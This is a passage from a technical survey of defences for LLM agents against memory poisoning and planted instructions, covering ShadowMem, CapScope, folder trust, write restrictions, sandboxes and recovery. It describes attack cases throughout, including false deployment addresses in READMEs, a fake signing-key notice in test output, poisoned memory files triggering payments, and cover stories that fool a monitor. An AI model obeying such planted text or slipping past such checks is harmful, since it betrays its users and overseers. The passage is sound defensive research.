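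The survey on long-term memory security describes two systems with similar rules and reports formal checks of those rules instead of attack tests. PerMIT prompts the user to confirm an exact value for a particular tool, and a machine-checked proof covers its core. TMA-NM raises trust only through verified sources and explicit endorsements, so repeating a claim in several notes does not make it more credible. These checks hold for any wording, but only if the real system labels its sources correctly.

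An attacker may also try to trigger the endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agents, keeps data untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement step. *SafeFlow* (2026) similarly lets a model point out evidence for releasing data, but the model's explanation cannot authorize the release by itself.

Users are the weak point of this approach. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent questions cause fatigue and leave users open to manipulation. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick the user into a real confirmation. A good provenance record would at least make the question easier to answer. For example, a user asked to approve a deployment to server X would have a reason to check the address if the request showed that the address came from an outside library's README.

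### Shadow memory

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, a system that keeps a second memory for security only. A small model updates this memory after each step with the user's goal and any warning signs, then uses it to approve or block the agent's next action. This helps against attacks whose steps look harmless individually, such as finding a confidential file, looking up an outside contact and emailing the file.

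The shadow memory covers a single run and is a summary written by a model, so it isn't a provenance record. Wang and colleagues also exclude memory poisoning from their study. But they tested adaptive attackers more thoroughly than the provenance researchers did, and their results show how a summary can fail.

In the main test, the user was the attacker and tried to spread a harmful task over several tool calls. ShadowMem reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 8.3 percent, and the agent still completed 94.4 percent of legitimate tasks. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25.0 percent when the attacker could also read the shadow memory and the reasons for each rejection, and used a strong coding agent to revise the attack. These percentages are consistent with two, three and six successes in 24 attacks.

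An earlier version without special training was easier to fool. When it read a false claim that the security team had approved an action, it copied the claim into the shadow memory as background, much as compaction turns a line in a README into a project fact. Training mostly fixed this, and the model began to record such claims as warning signs.

The strongest attacker then switched from giving orders to supplying innocent explanations. To get a confidential document deleted, it described the file as an outdated copy and explained in advance each detail that might look suspicious. ShadowMem accepted the story because nothing in the run contradicted it. A provenance record would not have helped, since it would correctly have listed the user as the source. If the same story came from a README, the record would show that the user had not written it.

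## Context scoping, write restrictions and recovery

A harness can limit the damage from planted text without knowing its source. It can keep the text out of most sessions, stop the agent from copying it into important files, or restrict what the agent can do after reading it. If these measures fail, someone has to remove the text and everything the agent derived from it.

### Scoping by project, folder, task, user and time

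Context scoping limits which stored content can enter which sessions or tasks.

| Scope | Example | What it would stop | What still gets through |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Project | Claude Code keeps its automatic notes separately for each Git repository | A note from one project affecting another | Later sessions in the same project |
| Folder | A rules file loads only when the agent reads matching files | A rule about test files affecting other work | A planted rule that names no files and so always loads |
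| Task | An agent that sorts bug reports loads no notes about payments | Harm during unrelated tasks | Harm during the task the attacker had in mind |
| User | Each user has a separate memory | Attacks through a shared memory, such as MINJA | An email to the user's own agent |
| Time | Notes expire after a month | Reliance on old facts | An attack that takes effect within the month |

Folder scoping in Claude Code mainly saves space in the context window. Whoever writes a rule also chooses its scope, so an attacker can leave out the file pattern that would limit it. Anthropic says that personal rules in the user's home directory load in every project, so they are a more valuable target. Project scoping also has a gap, because all working copies of a repository on one machine share the same notes. An agent that tries out a stranger's branch in a separate copy can still write a note that is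 available in the main copy.

Task scoping probably removes less risk than it seems to. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, models rarely acted on a planted memory during unrelated tasks. Most of the harm therefore comes from tasks where the memory looks relevant, and a relevance-based scoping rule would still load the memory for those tasks.

Expiry works only if the agent records the date in the note. *MemSecBench* gives the example of a PDF with a payment procedure valid until June 30. If the agent saves the account details without the date, it may pay an invoice into the old account in July.

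### Folder trust

Folder trust scopes context for a whole project at once. In Gemini CLI, the user can trust a folder, trust its parent, or decline. If the user declines, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and environment files, does not connect to MCP servers, and asks before every tool call. The trust prompt lists any hooks, skills and servers found in the folder and flags dangerous settings, which gives the user more information than Claude Code's 2025 prompt did.

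Google's *Trusted Folders* describes the feature as off by default, but SafeDep reports that the prompt appears in every new folder, so anyone still using Gemini CLI should check the setting. Trusting a parent folder is riskier than it looks because the trust extends to every repository the user later downloads there.

According to the advisory in Miggo's *GHSA wpqr 6v78 jr5g*, Gemini CLI used to trust the folder automatically in headless mode, which could let a stranger's pull request run code through a planted environment file. With folder trust on, the CLI now stops with an error unless the operator has explicitly trusted the folder. Setting the bypass flag for a job that reviews strangers' code brings the risk back.

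The code editor Zed has the safer default of starting every project in a restricted mode, although tools the user has installed globally still run (Zed, *worktree trust*).

### CapScope: permissions outside the context window

A harness can also limit what an agent may do. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which fixes a coding agent's permissions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

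Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. An orchestrating agent plans the work and starts two others, a runner that runs the tests and a patcher that edits the code. A planted test file prints an official-looking notice that the signing key has changed and that the new one belongs in a certain source file. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. CapScope blocks the requested edit because the runner, which received the notice, has no permission to write. A list of forbidden actions would not catch the edit, since the job requires editing source files.

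To set the permissions, CapScope gives a separate model call only the user's request and the names of the project's files. The model proposes what the task will need, and ordinary code turns the proposal into a ceiling for the session. When the orchestrator starts another agent, that agent gets only permissions within the ceiling. Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the arguments, such as whether a file lies under a certain folder. A call to tool t with arguments a runs only if the agent's own set of permissions, Σ, contains a pair for which

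eff(t) = e and φ(a) = true

Here eff(t) is the kind of effect the tool has. The harness keeps Σ outside the context window, so planted text can make the model request an action but cannot add a permission. Each session starts with a new permission set, so an attacker can't accumulate permissions across sessions.

Bouras and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-Flash on five small Python repairs. They placed the attacker's request in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The request was for the agent to run a project utility or write to a file, neither of which the repair required.

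| Permissions | Attack took effect | Repair succeeded | Average time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The model still requested the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the improvement came from the permission checks. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads before it assigns work. Text planted there can influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask and therefore which permissions the next agent gets.

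Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the initial proposal had omitted permission to edit the source file. In two others, the runner found the correct fix but could not apply it, and the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The other three passed the tests but ran past the 15-minute limit. The four-repair difference between CapScope and the unrestricted agents could easily be due to chance.

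The extra time is clearer, but every run contained an attack, and the model often repeated its request after a refusal, so ordinary work might slow down less. But larger tasks would give the initial proposal more chances to omit something.

CapScope can't prevent misuse of permissions that an agent legitimately has. A patcher that reads a malicious comment can still write anywhere in its permitted folder, and a permitted test command can run malicious test code. A hook would presumably bypass the check, since it involves no tool call.

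### Restricting writes to instructions and settings

An agent can't plant an instruction for a later session if it can't write to the files that session will load. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists the paths that Claude Code protects, including most of the .claude folder, Git's data and shell startup files. A general permission to edit files does not cover these paths, although one mode turns off the protection along with the other checks.

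The list leaves out a CLAUDE.md file at the top of a project, and it exempts Claude's automatic notes. Claude can therefore edit that CLAUDE.md without anyone's approval in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts. The classifier receives the contents of CLAUDE.md but not the results of tool calls, so text planted in the file might influence the classifier as well as Claude. A team can add a rule that blocks edits to the file.

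Codex makes the .git, .agents and .codex folders read-only in an otherwise writable workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the protection covers .agents and .codex when they exist as directories. That wording leaves open whether a command could create a missing one, the kind of gap behind CVE-2026-25725 in Claude Code. AGENTS.md is not protected by default, but a team could make it read-only with the path settings described in OpenAI's *Permissions*.

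If an agent needs to change a rule, it can propose the change for a person to review like code. This suits files in a repository but does not cover Claude Code's automatic notes, which are in the user's home directory. A reviewer may also overlook invisible characters or accept a false statement that sounds right. The project must require review for every change, since an attacker with a stolen token may otherwise push directly.

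### Keeping facts apart from rules

A memory system can store what an agent has learned separately from what it must obey. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes such a system for Claude Code, which attaches conditions to each note, such as a file, an event or a time. For example, when the agent first opens a file that has a note, the harness adds the note to the context. The note is labeled as recorded by an AI session and not endorsed by any person, and it includes a warning if the file has changed since the note was recorded.

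Saha did not test the system against an attacker. It would deliver a planted note as reliably as a true one, and a label in the text may be no more effective than the readable source notes that Xu and colleagues tested.

Keeping an agent's learned facts, rules of behavior and skills in separate files gives little protection by itself. OpenClaw already does this. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) poisoned each kind of file on a live agent connected to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, using four models. The agent carried out the harmful action in 74.4 percent of tests with poisoned facts, 64.3 percent with poisoned rules and 68.3 percent with poisoned skills, compared with 24.6 percent without poisoning. A false memory that refunds are routine can be as harmful as an instruction to issue one. The separation helps only if the harness prevents stored facts from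 authorizing actions.

### The cost to agents that learn

Wang and colleagues also measured the downside of write restrictions. They told the agent to be cautious about changing its own files and to wait for the owner's approval. The table shows the share of updates that the agent saved before and after this instruction.

| Model | Malicious updates | Legitimate updates |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
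| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

With the restriction, the average share of malicious updates that the models saved fell from 87.0 to 5.0 percent, and the share of legitimate ones fell from 100 to about 6 percent. The models hardly distinguished between the two, and Sonnet saved a slightly larger share of malicious updates than of legitimate ones. But some of the blocked updates may only have been waiting for an answer. An owner at the keyboard would have to answer a question for each update, and an unattended agent would save almost none. The restriction did not apply to skills, because installing a skill already puts its code in place.

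How much an agent loses without memory depends on the task. Saha had Claude Sonnet 5 add one feature to a large Java project, and all 12 runs passed the tests, with or without memory. When the harness delivered relevant notes through hooks, two runs took 95 and 102 turns. In a third run, the agent could reach the same notes only through memory tools, never opened them, and took 114 turns. Three runs are too few to establish a difference, but they suggest memory matters little for a single task of this kind.

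Blocking all writes would be a much greater loss for an agent that works on one project for weeks than for one doing a short task. In another of Saha's tests, a smaller model read ten facts once and then went through repeated compaction. The facts were missing from 106 of 108 summaries. When the harness stored them separately, it delivered them after all 138 compactions.

### Sandboxes and network limits

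A sandbox limits what a command can reach, though it doesn't stop a planted note from influencing the model. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default. Anthropic says that when it is on, commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds. They can connect to the network only through a proxy, which checks a list of allowed domains that starts out empty.

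Inside this sandbox, if a false line in a README led the agent to deploy to an attacker's server, the connection would normally need approval. The installation script in Cisco's demonstration could not have changed the user's global settings. However, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer by default, including files with passwords and keys. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval, unless the user disables this. Hooks, MCP servers and Claude's own file tools always run outside the sandbox.

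Codex has no network access by default. In its cloud version, a setup phase can download software, and the agent then works offline with the environment's secrets removed. According to *running codex safely*, OpenAI allows expected destinations for its own staff, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. These restrictions don't prevent harm that goes through a permitted channel. For example, a false account number can reach a payment through the service the user meant to use, and NVIDIA's planted file led the agent to put a delay in the code it proposed.

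To contain hooks too, a user has to run the entire agent process in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent with write access to its configuration can still leave a hook that runs unsandboxed at the next launch. On Linux, the process sandbox builds its list of protected files when it starts, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable files after an unattended run. Starting each task in a new container would remove most planted files, but also any useful notes that nobody copied out.

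### Recovery step by step

Suppose the agent did save the false deployment address from the README and later merged it with a true note about running the tests. Cleaning up would involve these steps:

1. Stop any running sessions. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) notes that restoring a database does not remove corrupted reasoning from a model's context window.
2. Find the entry. Claude Code's memory command lists the instruction files in use and opens the folder of notes, which are plain text. Searching for the server's address is better than searching for the README's wording, which the agent may have changed.
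3. Find what the agent derived from it, such as the merged note or a deployment script. A provenance record makes this much easier. Without one, someone has to check everything the agent wrote after reading the README.
4. Restore a snapshot from before the first bad write, or repair the affected entries one at a time. A snapshot also discards every legitimate note saved since then.
5. Look for copies in code, other notes, other Git branches, user settings, caches and the memories of other agents. Correct or block the README as well, or the agent may save the same claim again.
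6. Start a new session and make the request that triggered the harm, in an environment where it can do no damage.

Deleting only the original would leave the merged note and the script in place. In Leong's experiment, agents that could no longer recall a planted rule found it again through a document search. Summaries and search indexes can also retain the content.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restarted from an earlier snapshot may repeat an action it has already taken, such as a payment, unless the harness has recorded that action.

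*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a written record of each deletion. It would list the places and derived entries checked, the tests run, the places that could not be reached, and any remaining traces. If a developer has trained a model on the agent's records, the check has to cover that model too.

### Tests of deletion and rollback

*Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and none of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. A few other studies from 2026 report success rates.

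Gao and colleagues deleted the planted record from memory and then repeated the search and the request. Normal behavior returned in more than 90 percent of cases, whether the record was harmful alone, in combination with others or only under a certain condition. However, the researchers already knew exactly which record to delete.

*MemSecBench* left the agent to find the bad entry, giving it the same neutral cleanup request in every case. It covered 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. A repair counted only if it removed the harmful content and kept every required legitimate memory. Agents managed this in 56.1 percent of the poisoned cases. The rate differed by up to 41.3 percentage points between a harness's built-in memory and an alternative. The two studies measured success differently, but the gap between their results suggests that much of the difficulty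 is in finding the entry and removing it without losing legitimate memories.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 planted entries and scores each recovery method as

2EU / (E + U) × R

E is the share of planted entries removed, U is the share of useful memories kept, and R is the resistance to the attack coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because U is zero. Deleting the entries flagged by content detectors scored only 0.036, because the detectors checked for attack patterns and leaked secrets, not plausible false statements.

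The hardest entries combined a planted instruction with a true fact from a trusted source. Every automatic method except wiping the memory failed on all of them, because deleting the entry would also have deleted the fact. The system's recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to review.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) presents DREAM, a system that gradually weakens suspicious memories and strengthens the others. If it wrongly suspects a harmless memory, weakening that memory should do less damage than deleting it immediately. The paper reports a good balance between security and usefulness, but weakening a memory does not remove a script the agent has already written.

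An agent might reproduce deleted text by guessing, so tests of deletion need a comparison with agents that never saw the text. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes After-DeleteBench, which compares these agents with ones that saw the text before its deletion. The benchmark checks whether the agents can reconstruct the text, save it again or recall it in a later session.

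These studies examine agents' memories, not whole workspaces. The closest evidence on repositories comes from the Miasma campaign, where many owners cleaned only the default branch or nothing at all.

### Measures against each kind of artifact

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured a benefit against that kind of artifact, even if the benefit was partial or came with drawbacks. "Plausible" means the mechanism should help but the evidence is indirect.

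| Measure | Memory entries | Instruction files | Hooks | History and existing code | Caches |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Separate storage per project or user | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | No help | Plausible |
| Expiry dates | Plausible | Plausible | No help | No help | Plausible |
| Folder trust | No help | Plausible | Plausible | No help | No help |
| CapScope | Plausible | Tested | No help | Tested for source comments | Plausible for text, no help for code |
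| Write restrictions | Tested | Tested | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Review of changes | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | No help |
| Facts kept apart from rules | Plausible | Plausible | No help | No help | No help |
| Sandbox for shell commands, with network limits | Plausible | Plausible | No help once planted | Plausible | Plausible |
| Isolation of the whole agent | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
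| Deletion or rollback | Tested | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
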